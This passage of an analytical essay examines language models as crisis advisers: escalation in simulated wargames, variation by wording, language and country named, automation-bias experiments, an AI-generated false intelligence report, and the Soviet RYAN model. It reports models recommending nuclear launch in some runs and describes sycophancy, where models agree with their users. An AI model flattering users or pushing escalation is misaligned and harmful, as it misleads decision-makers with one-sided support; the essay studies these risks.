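| Time pressure | Announce and enforce a deadline, or leave the same scenario open-ended | Escalation rises with the deadline, even when the stakes are identical |
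| Treating it as a game | Show scores and turn numbers, or present the same facts as ordinary briefings | Escalation rises with the scoreboard |

The last four features each have two forms, which makes 16 combinations. If a researcher ran 20 games of each combination, every feature would divide the 320 games into two groups of 160. The standard error of the difference between the two groups would be at most about 5.6 percentage points, small enough to detect an effect of 20 points reliably. Payne's 21 games would provide little more than one game per combination, but 320 games would be affordable with language models as the players.

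The researchers would need to test combinations because the effect of one cause may depend on another. An instruction to win might cause little escalation in an open-ended crisis but a great deal on the last turn before a deadline. An experiment that varied only the instruction and never set a deadline would miss this. The researchers would also have to keep the scoring rule the same, or vary it as a fifth feature, because a rule that awards territory to the more aggressive side could produce escalation regardless of the other features.

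If training text is the main cause of escalation, the government should look for a different model for the escort tool or retrain the one it has. If objectives matter most, how a staff officer describes the government's goals to the tool could affect its advice more than the choice of model does.

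## How advice changes with wording, language and the country named

An AI adviser's recommendation should change when the government's goals change, but not when the options are reordered or the question is asked in another language. Advice is stable if the same facts produce the same recommendation, and if recommendations differ only because of facts that matter to the decision, such as the size of the neighbour's navy.

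Advice can be flawed because of run-to-run variation, wording effects or a lean. Run-to-run variation is a difference between answers to the same question, which anyone can detect by asking again. A wording effect comes from a change that leaves the facts alone, such as a synonym or a translation. Repeating the question doesn't reveal it, because the wording stays the same. A lean is a steady tendency to favour some states over others. A tool with a strong lean can give the same answer every time and so look dependable.

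Suppose the escort tool recommends escorts in 60 per cent of runs. Two officials who each ask once will get opposite advice 48 per cent of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). If each instead takes the majority of five answers, their results will still differ 43 per cent of the time. Stability is only a minimum requirement, because a tool that recommended escorts in every crisis would be perfectly stable but useless.

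### The same question, asked again

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) let models answer in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. Five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, advised an American president on a crisis with China over Taiwan. Each simulation collected 20 answers to the same question, and software scored how much each pair differed in meaning, from 0 for identical texts to about 1 for unrelated ones.

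To interpret the scores, the researchers altered a set of ordinary answers to general questions. Replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, rearranging sentences gave 0.17, and changing the meaning while keeping the form gave 0.37. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differed in meaning, and the answers from all five models varied by more than rewording could explain. In one pair of GPT-4 answers, which scored 0.73, the first was to withdraw a destroyer for repairs and send no more troops. The second was to spend $200 million on automated defences and allow sailors to use flares and sound cannon against Chinese militia boats.

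The score does not measure how much a difference matters. Both of those answers began with an appeal to the United Nations, which a minister might consider the main point. Two answers that differed only in whether to withdraw the destroyer could get a low score, although that might be the only thing the minister wanted to know. The models' answers varied less when the question concerned a specific incident, in which an American ship misfired and caused Chinese casualties, probably because fewer responses make sense then than in a general crisis.

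Newer models are also unstable. In the Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, Jensen and colleagues found that five answers to the same escalation question all agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The benchmark also has 25 scenarios each on arms control (whether to cooperate with an agreement that limits nuclear weapons), non-proliferation (how strongly to act against another state's nuclear programme) and proliferation (whether to seek nuclear weapons). Changing the states and adding sentences turned its 151 scenarios into 9,514 questions.

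All five answers agreed on 65 per cent of arms-control questions, 63 per cent of non-proliferation questions and 99 per cent of proliferation questions, where the models almost always advised against seeking nuclear weapons. On escalation, agreement ranged from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. Gemini also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model, so its consistency was not a sign of caution. DeepSeek made 78 per cent of its nuclear recommendations on questions to which it gave a non-nuclear answer in another run.

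### Changes that leave the facts alone

Some of that disagreement may come from the order of the options, because Jensen and colleagues reshuffled them for every run. Order mattered little on escalation. Models chose each of the five positions between 17 and 23 per cent of the time, close to the 20 per cent expected if order had no effect. But on arms control, which had only two options, Llama chose the second 65 per cent of the time. That is the rate expected if it took the second option regardless of content in about three answers out of ten. A staff officer who always lists "send the escorts" last could influence the advice without knowing it.

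Shrivastava and colleagues tested the effect of rewording by writing 20 versions of the Taiwan question with the same meaning. They turned off the randomness in the models' word choice so that only the question's wording varied. The answers still differed more than answers with the same meaning should, but the effect was modest and clearly smaller than the variation between identical runs at the models' default setting. The answers varied more when the researchers also changed the crisis, the model's role or the deciding country. The researchers treated these versions as calling for the same decision, which is debatable because a different crisis involves different facts.

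The same difficulty affects the nuclear benchmark's framing sentences. Jensen and colleagues added one sentence saying that the crisis threatened the acting state's survival and a second mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Together, the two sentences raised the share of nuclear threats and strikes by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The share did not change significantly for the other five models. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's share changed significantly.

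A threat to a state's survival is highly relevant, so the five models whose answers didn't change may have failed to take it into account. The sentence about a nuclear strike is different, because nuclear use was already on the list of options. Since the benchmark always added the two sentences together, it can't show which of them affected the other models' answers. Payne's comparison of loss and gain wording is a cleaner test because it left the choice itself unchanged. The wording had the expected effect with only two exceptions, both in the trade dispute.

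### One crisis in four languages

The largest wording effects come from translation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Rian Touchent gave nine models the same crisis in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese. In the crisis, two invented nations, Alpha and Beta, compete for a resource called oranium, and the model advises Alpha. Each round, both sides choose a level of pressure from 0 to 10. Level 0 is passing, 1 is a formal protest, 5 is a blockade, 8 is full-scale war, 9 is arming nuclear weapons and 10 is launching them. Only Alpha has nuclear weapons.

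The first nine rounds are fixed, so the model makes only one choice, in the last round, when Alpha has already armed its weapons. Launching wins with certainty and carries no risk of retaliation. The model's instructions are to win and do not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent varied how much Alpha needed to launch. Alpha controlled 55 per cent of the oranium to Beta's 10 when it was winning and 10 per cent to Beta's 55 when it was losing, and each side controlled 30 per cent when they were level. For some of the models, the table gives the share of 30 runs in which each one launched.

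| Model and Alpha's position | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, winning | 40 per cent | 0 | 0 | 17 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, level | 93 per cent | 17 per cent | 90 per cent | 97 per cent |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, losing | 97 per cent | 90 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Claude Opus 4.6, losing | 90 per cent | 43 per cent | 57 per cent | 57 per cent |
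| Gemini Pro 3.1, winning | 53 per cent | 13 per cent | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |

Five other models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, launched most of the time in every language. In the examples that Touchent prints, the models that declined to launch still chose level 8, full-scale war.

To separate the effect of the question's language from that of the reasoning, Touchent told Claude Sonnet, in the winning position, to do all its analysis in a particular language. With an English question, Claude launched in 93 per cent of runs when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese question, the figures were 80 and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. The instruction itself also had a large effect. Claude was presumably already reasoning in English when given an English question, but telling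 it to do so raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

Touchent's explanation is that each language has its own associations. Japanese has a prefix, *hibaku*, that marks people and things, including pianos and streetcars, as survivors of the atomic bomb. English has no equivalent. When Claude Sonnet was winning, its reasoning included moral terms such as "civilians" in 80 per cent of Japanese runs and 43 per cent of English ones. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 runs with such terms and in 11 of the 17 without.

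This may well explain part of the table, but not all of it. French has no such prefix, yet Claude Sonnet never launched in French when it was winning. Gemini's launch rate nearly doubled in French and Portuguese, which a theory about Japanese memory doesn't predict. The models almost never mentioned Hiroshima, and the moral terms may have accompanied the decision without causing it. A Claude model also translated the questions, so small translation differences could have contributed. However, Gemini's drop in Japanese suggests that Claude's own habits are not the only cause.

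This evidence doesn't show that the Japanese answers were correct and the English ones wrong, because launching was the best move under the rules of the game. Still, a minister would probably want an adviser to mention millions of deaths, and to do so in every language.

### Which states the models advise to use force

Country bias is harder to identify than a wording effect, because real differences between states can justify different advice. In the nuclear benchmark's escalation scenarios, which were identical except for the country named, models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 per cent of answers for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. But Pakistan's policy is to threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a smaller follow-up test a quarter of the answers for China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons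 first. Jensen and colleagues therefore decline to call the differences bias.

Their caution is justified, but the differences raise another problem. A model that advises North Korea to make nuclear threats because North Korea already makes them is predicting what the government would do, although it was asked what the government should do. The answer might help an official who wants to anticipate North Korea, but as advice to a government it mostly repeats existing policy.

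An earlier benchmark by several of the same researchers gave nearly the opposite result for the United States. In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025) wrote 400 scenarios, 100 each on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, and inserted different countries to produce 66,473 questions for seven models. When the only choices were to use force or not, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time. No model recommended it that often to China, India or Russia. The models were also generally less likely to recommend intervention to China and Russia.

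These findings are compatible. A country with the strongest conventional forces has more reason to use them and less need to threaten nuclear war, and the two benchmarks used different models and options. Calling language models "hawkish" or "dovish" towards the United States is therefore misleading unless the kind of force is named. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions* attributes the bias in escalation to training data, but the researchers had no access to that data and did not test the explanation.

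In CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended force in about 17 per cent of the two-option escalation questions and Llama 3.1 8B in about 45 per cent. When the questions also offered a threat of force as a third option, Llama 3.1 8B chose to use force 26 percentage points more often than Llama 3.1 70B, while Gemini mostly switched to the threat. A later version of the study, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), added DeepSeek V3, which was among the more escalatory models.

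Differences were smaller on the other subjects. Every model recommended cooperation to each of the five countries more than 75 per cent of the time, and most often advised countries to balance against a rising power instead of joining it or leaving others to oppose it. The differences between models were statistically significant only on escalation. A model's behaviour in one area also does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. In the nuclear benchmark, Claude was among the least forceful models on escalation but refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

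### Votes in the Security Council

Neither benchmark has correct answers to compare the models' answers with, but voting records provide some. Choi, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *As Eastern Powers, I Will Veto*, asked four models to vote as each permanent member of the UN Security Council on 66 draft resolutions that had failed between 2013 and 2024. The table compares the number of "no" votes the models cast with the number in the real record, rounded to whole votes.

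| Country | Real votes against | GPT-4o mini | Llama 3.3 | Mistral Small | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 | 11 | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Britain | 16 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 15 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Russia | 32 | 63 | 29 | 19 | 13 |
| China | 12 | 46 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

Choi and colleagues define a lean as a gap between how a country behaves and how the model portrays it. By that standard, GPT-4o mini clearly made Russia and China too hostile and the Western powers too agreeable. The other three models produced too few no votes for all five countries, so part of their apparent favour towards the West may be due to this general tendency. The direction of a lean also depended on the test. The models often named the United States when asked directly which country was more irresponsible, although they made it too supportive in the votes.

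Models built to reason at length came closer to the real votes, and DeepSeek-R1 was the most accurate for four of the five countries. Choi and colleagues also tried to correct the original four models by giving them past votes and the speeches that explained them. This raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy score for Russia from 41 to 59 out of 100 but cut Llama's from 72 to 54.

*Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines* (Choi, Choi and Jang, 2026), a larger follow-up with 722 records, found the same pattern across five tests. In the least convincing test, the researchers falsely told models that a veto had blocked a resolution and asked which country had cast it. The models mostly named Russia, which the researchers count as bias. But Russia cast the most votes against resolutions in the earlier data, so a good forecaster with no other information would name Russia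 every time.

A model playing the neighbour's captains should match reality, but one judging whether an action was lawful should give the same act the same verdict whoever committed it. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested whether models do this, using 5,600 pairs of questions about legally equivalent acts by different countries. All seven models treated countries in tension or at war more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones, partly because they refused to answer, or rejected the question's premise, more often for some countries than others. A test of the escort tool with invented countries could therefore miss this uneven treatment.

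### Allies who ask different models

Allies may consult the same model in different languages. Take Touchent's crisis with the two sides level. If one official asks Claude Sonnet in English and a colleague in an allied government asks in Japanese, the chance that exactly one of them is told to launch is

0.93 × 0.83 + 0.07 × 0.17 ≈ 78 per cent.

If both ask in English, it is 13 per cent. Each government might conclude that the other has secret information or different interests, when the only difference is the language. Few real questions will produce such a large difference between languages, and the effect on choices that don't involve nuclear weapons is unknown.

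Using different models can also divide allies. If two governments are drafting a Security Council resolution, one might get a forecast from GPT-4o mini that Russia will almost certainly vote against it, while the other gets a forecast from Mistral that Russia will probably abstain. They would then plan quite different negotiations. *Bias in the East, Bias in the West* (2026) compared American and Chinese models on 60 political issues in English and Chinese. The language of the question mattered more on issues about China, especially sovereignty and human rights, while the model's country of origin mattered more on American governance and foreign policy. Allies who agreed to use one model could therefore still get different accounts of a dispute over Chinese sovereignty if they asked in different languages.

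When allies use the same model, their agreement adds little evidence, just as when they share simulation software. They would learn more by exchanging the exact question, the model and language used, and the full range of answers than a single recommendation.

### Whether milder advice is better

Elbaum and Panter (2025) argue in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can reduce escalation with simple changes. They reran the 14-day game by Rivera and colleagues, starting without a crisis. One small model, Mistral-7B, played every country, and they ran each version ten times.

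| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38 per cent |
| Temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48 per cent |
| Instruction to balance goals against the risk of unwanted responses | 4.61 | 28 per cent |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57 per cent |

Temperature is the setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. A lower temperature makes likely words likelier and unlikely ones rarer. If a model chooses word *i* with probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

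pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T).

For example, suppose a model has a 50 per cent chance of choosing "protest" as its next word, 30 per cent for "blockade" and 20 per cent for "strike". At a temperature of 0.5, "protest" rises to 66 per cent and "strike" falls to 11. But if "strike" had started at 50 per cent, it would have risen to 66. A low temperature makes advice more repetitive, and it made this model milder presumably because its most likely actions were mild. It also hides how close the choice was, which a minister may want to know.

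The instruction about de-escalation works more directly, since it tells the model what to think about. With it, there were no nuclear strikes in the ten runs, though they had been rare without it. Escalation still rose during the game, but by the last day it was about 40 per cent lower than without the instruction. Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training as a hard test, but larger models may respond differently. The game also doesn't measure whether countries achieved their objectives, as they acknowledge, so a country could get an excellent score while giving up everything its government wanted.

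Whether milder advice is better depends on which recommendations change. Suppose that force is the right choice in 20 of 100 crises. A tool recommends it in 16 of those 20, and wrongly in 32 of the other 80. An instruction to de-escalate halves both figures, to 8 and 16. The tool's errors fall from 36 to 28, which looks like progress, but it now misses 12 of the 20 crises that called for force, up from 4. If a missed crisis does three times as much harm as a needless use of force, the total harm rises from

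3 × 4 + 32 = 44 to 3 × 12 + 16 = 52.

The instruction helps if the two mistakes are equally harmful. In the escort case, a tool that always advised restraint would be right if the warships provoked the neighbour and wrong if they cut the risk of war from 35 to 20 per cent. It would not help the minister judge which was more likely.

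## How officials come to rely on machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have prompted doubt. Researchers call it an error of commission when an official acts on the machine's wrong advice, and an error of omission when an official fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, an embassy would make an error of omission if it dismissed reports of troops massing at a border because an early-warning model showed a low risk.

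Relying on a machine can be good judgment rather than bias, since a well-tested tool may deserve more trust than an official's hunch. People can also trust machines too little and reject good advice because a machine produced it, a mistake called algorithm aversion. Some ministers will have made up their minds before anyone ran the tool, and want its output only to persuade colleagues. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the minister would have done if the tool had given the opposite advice.

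| Behaviour | In the escort case | If the tool had advised the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | The minister sends the escorts because the tool did well in tests on similar crises | The minister would probably keep the ships at home |
| Automation bias | The minister sends them although the naval attaché has good evidence that the neighbour will open fire | The minister would keep them at home, whatever the attaché's evidence |
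| Algorithm aversion | The minister ignores well-tested advice to send them because it came from a computer | The minister would ignore that advice too |
| Support for a settled decision | The minister chose escorts last week and quotes the tool in cabinet | The minister would send them anyway and not mention the tool |

In three of the four rows, the tool recommends escorts and the minister sends them, so the decision alone doesn't show why the minister sent them. The hardest case to detect is probably the one where the minister had already decided and used the recommendation as support, because the minister has a motive to present this as justified trust.

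### Experiments with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults responded to advice when identifying military aircraft. About 1,000 people took part in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. They had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten more with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

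In most rounds, the participant then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested or still undergoing testing, and they decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received a recommendation. When the advice came from the AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised the rate by less than 2 percentage points.

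Some participants switched from a wrong answer to a right one, so a changed answer isn't always a sign of automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, close to what guessing would produce, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The advice in this experiment was no better than chance, but participants had no way of knowing that.

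*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that distinguishes between following correct and wrong advice. In May 2025 the researchers gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where the visible features were enough to identify the aircraft, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those with correct advice, and the survey group did so in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for other differences between the groups. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a well-tested adviser as for an untested one, while the survey group hardly distinguished between the two.

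West Point's training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't establish that. The cadets were better at the task to begin with, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52, though the difference remained when the researchers controlled for this. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time far more people had seen a chatbot present false information as fact.

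Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 trials, about as many as there would be if the researchers counted every easier round with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524). That would include rounds in which the advice matched an answer the cadet already had right, and a cadet who kept that answer would be counted as rejecting the advice.

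Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, but it offers only limited evidence about how ministers make decisions. The participants were cadets rather than serving officers, and the design could not detect errors of omission. The cadets could also check the right answer on the screen by looking at details such as the shape of a wing, whereas nobody can check a neighbouring state's intentions by sight.

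Improving a tool may also make people check it less. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Suppose a tool is wrong in 30 of 100 crises, and wary officials catch 80 per cent of the errors, so they act on 6. A better tool is wrong in only 5, but officials trust it and catch only 10 per cent of the errors, so they act on an average of 4.5. Cutting the tool's errors by five sixths has therefore reduced the number officials act on by only a quarter.

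Language models seem to encourage this habit. *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes Wharton research in which users spent less and less time checking a model's answers and relied on its judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Defense One (2026) quotes a related warning that experienced analysts may stop using the intuition that helps them recognise rare exceptions. Wars are rare exceptions, so this would be a serious loss, though it is harder to measure than a wrong answer about an aircraft.

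### How a recommendation gains authority

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and called off the operation.

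The report's format may have mattered as much as its error. A report "formatted like any other", as The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes it, looks as though somebody has already asked the follow-up questions that a reader would put to a chatbot. Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune* reports that, according to CNN's sources, AI had also put analysts under pressure to publish faster, and younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools too readily. The sources are anonymous, and the claim that the report almost started a war comes from one of them. Officials caught the mistake, but only after commanders had treated the report as accurate.

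A recommendation can also gain authority without any factual error, simply because each reader summarises it for the next. The result of the toy model of the strait, which depended heavily on how often the neighbour's captains opened fire, might reach the minister like this:

| Who writes | Text |
|---|---|
| Modeller | War in 22 per cent of runs with escorts (6 to 64, depending on the captains) and 34 per cent without |
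| Head of analysis | War in 22 per cent of runs with escorts and 34 per cent without |
| Minister's private office | Escorts cut the risk of war by about a third |
| Cabinet paper | Modelling supports sending the escorts |

Each summary is fair to the line above it, but the range was dropped first, and it was the most important part because it included the possibility that escorts make war more likely. If each of the three summaries has a 70 per cent chance of keeping a caveat, the caveat reaches the cabinet 34 per cent of the time (0.7³).

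In 1984, uncertainty dropped out of American intelligence estimates in much the same way, though no computer was involved. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that was declassified in 2015, examined how analysts had judged Soviet fears of an American nuclear attack. In two estimates that year, analysts expressed a strong belief that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board found that the evidence did not justify such certainty, and that the United States knew very little about how the Kremlin made decisions. The analysts mentioned other explanations in both estimates, but explained away facts that didn't fit their conclusion.

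Secrecy then kept the correction from the people who needed it. When analysts changed their minds in 1988, they put the new view in an annex to a restricted estimate, and even fewer people could read the annex than the estimate itself. A more widely circulated estimate that December repeated the old doubts. A simulation's recommendation could easily circulate widely while its assumptions stay in such an annex, or with a supplier that refuses to publish its code.

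The layout of a briefing and the time available can add to the effect. If the paper puts "send the escorts" first and works it out in detail, officials will tend to discuss every other option as a departure from it. A minister with ten minutes before cabinet can perhaps question one assumption, and the cabinet paper in the table does not mark the one about the captains as the one to question. A tool that answers within seconds will also often provide the first judgement, and the board quotes an earlier review on "perseveration", a British term for letting early judgements affect later ones even after contrary evidence arrives.

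### Models that agree with their users

Language models tend to agree with the person asking, which researchers call sycophancy. According to Washington Technology, a Princeton paper from February 2026 found that a popular chatbot's ordinary answers affected users much as one-sided evidence would, "increasing confidence but bringing them no closer to the truth".

The harm comes from mistaking agreement for independent support. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that escorts are the right choice, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An independent adviser who is right three times out of four agrees. Agreement from this adviser is three times as likely if the minister is right as if the minister is wrong, so the odds rise to 4.5 to 1, or 82 per cent. Now suppose the adviser is a model that agrees with its user in 90 per cent of cases when the user is right and 80 per cent when the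 user is wrong. The odds should rise only to

1.5 × 0.90 / 0.80 ≈ 1.7 to 1,

or 63 per cent. A minister who treats the model as an independent adviser will be 19 points too confident.

A minister's preference can shape the model's analysis even if the minister never uses the model. An aide who knows that the minister favours escorts may ask the model to "set out the case for escorts and assess it", and the defence ministry may do the same. The minister then receives two papers with machine analysis in favour of escorts, and may not realise that both resulted from the minister's own preference.

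Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, argues that overconfidence of this kind could be especially dangerous in a nuclear crisis, where a leader might come to believe that a first strike would disarm the enemy. Calabria also argues that a more capable AI may make fewer routine errors but mislead more convincingly when it is wrong. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but it is consistent with the calculation about better tools and less careful checking.

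### The Soviet RYAN programme

In the mid-1970s, the Soviet intelligence service, the KGB, developed a computer model to warn of conditions in which the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. The model is usually known as RYAN, though the declassified review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board uses VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB had advised the Politburo, the top Soviet leadership, that it could no longer assess the balance of power without such a model, and began using it in 1979.

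The model contained 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts considered decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new figures, and the state planning agency supplied secret data on the budget, the labour force and currency reserves. The program fixed American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it. Its designers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at a score of 60, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score had dropped to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military were to warn the leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. Reports based on the model reportedly went to the Politburo every month.

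This score measured relative power, not American intentions. The connection between them was a premise that the KGB's analysts started from, namely that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. Suppose the score stood at 50, and American power then grew by 3 per cent a year and Soviet power by 1 per cent. After five years the score would be

50 × (1.01 / 1.03)⁵ ≈ 45,

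even if nobody in Washington had given a moment's thought to starting a war. The model may have been fairly accurate about the balance itself. The board cites later American simulations in which only a fraction of Soviet nuclear forces survived a surprise attack. The weak point was the assumption about how a foreign government would behave, as it was in the simulated strait.

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a major conference of the agency that the new American administration was preparing for war. The KGB made collecting signs of a nuclear attack its top priority, and gave a new unit until November to work out what its officers abroad should look for. Some of those officers thought the requirements were badly designed because they had been rushed. The requirements covered the president's airborne headquarters, the flow of money and gold on Wall Street, and movements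 of fine jewellery and rare paintings, among other things. From February 1983, KGB stations in NATO countries had to report every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing new.

None of the political officers working on RYAN in London believed an attack was imminent, and two of them complained to their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the London station was partly to blame because it had sent alarming reports to meet the demand for them. According to a CIA monograph (1997), the KGB also abandoned its normal caution in collecting warning signs and relied heavily on East German intelligence.

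Moscow's fear led to the orders, the orders led to alarming reports, and the reports seemed to confirm the fear. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of an attack is 1 per cent and headquarters receives ten alarming reports. If it assumes that each report is twice as likely when an attack is coming as when it isn't, it will conclude that the chance has risen to 91 per cent. But if a station under pressure would send an alarming report 95 per cent of the time when an attack is coming and 90 per cent of the time when it isn't, ten such reports should raise the chance only to 1.7 per cent.

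The board did not know the individual items in the model's database, so it is unclear how far these reports affected the score. The circle could have worked without the computer, but the computer may have made the fear more respectable. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that this made a model presented as scientific appeal to them.

### RYAN and the war scare of 1983

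From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO practised its procedures for releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later concluded that Soviet military leaders may have been seriously concerned that the exercise was cover for a real attack, and that the United States may have placed relations "on a hair trigger".

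People still disagree about whether the fear was genuine. The National Security Archive (2015), a research organisation that fought for 12 years to have the review released, says it shows that the war scare was real. The Archive acknowledges "vehement disagreements" among policymakers and historians, one of whom called the debate an echo chamber of inadequate research. In a December 1983 analysis, also described by the Archive, the CIA judged that Moscow was playing up the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon. As late as December 1988, American analysts noted that Soviet leaders had not taken some of the precautions that a real fear of attack would justify. According to the CIA's monograph, the Kremlin also exploited the scare for political purposes at home.

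Even if Soviet leaders were genuinely afraid, the model may have contributed little to their fear. They also remembered Hitler's surprise attack of 1941, and they believed that the new American Pershing II missiles could reach Moscow from West Germany within minutes, because Warsaw Pact sources put the missile's range at 2,500 kilometres instead of the actual 1,800.

The board wrote that it "is not clear" how far the model was driving the Politburo's thinking. It found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the score, and the model apparently had no link to military operational plans. A 1988 American estimate called it possible that the results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. RYAN is therefore weak evidence that a computer nearly caused a nuclear war, though it is good evidence that an intelligence service can collect support for what it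 already assumes.

### The case for using the tools

Without machine advice, ministers rely on people, who often advise badly. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades and found that simple statistical rules did better. By mid-2026, the best language models were nearly as accurate as the best human forecasters. Banning the tools would leave ministers with advisers who may be less accurate and whose errors nobody has counted.

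The war scare supports this argument too. The American analysts who misjudged Soviet fears in 1984 were experienced, and their work looked careful. During Able Archer, Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, recommended not raising American readiness in response to the Soviet alert. That was probably the right choice, but the board called it "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told Perroots what the alert might mean. A tool that listed a few possible explanations, including genuine fear, would have been useful.

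Ignoring correct advice from a machine can also kill people. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

Groups of advisers make matters worse when they suppress dissent. The psychologist Irving Janis called this "groupthink" and cited the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961 as an example. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to Kennedy, objected to the plan in writing but said little in the meetings where it mattered. A language model has no career to risk by dissenting, and it can write the case against escorts in a minute, at almost no cost, and rewrite it after every change to the plan. The Lowy Institute's *Claude for Clausewitz?* describes stress-testing arguments as a better use of chatbots for foreign-policy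 analysts than writing.

This argument is strong, and the experiments with aircraft do little to weaken it because they did not test whether a model helps people choose better policies. The weakest part of the argument may be the machine critic. A model told to oppose every plan will object to good plans as well as bad ones, so its objections mean little until somebody has judged their merits. A minister can also ignore a chatbot without consequence, while a general whose objections are ignored may resign or talk to the press.

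### What would show that officials decide better

A tool can be right more often than the officials who use it and still make their decisions worse. Take a choice between two options. A tool helps when only the tool is right and the official switches to its answer, and it hurts when only the official is right and switches anyway:

gain = (cases where only the tool is right × share in which the official switches) − (cases where only the official is right × share in which the official switches).

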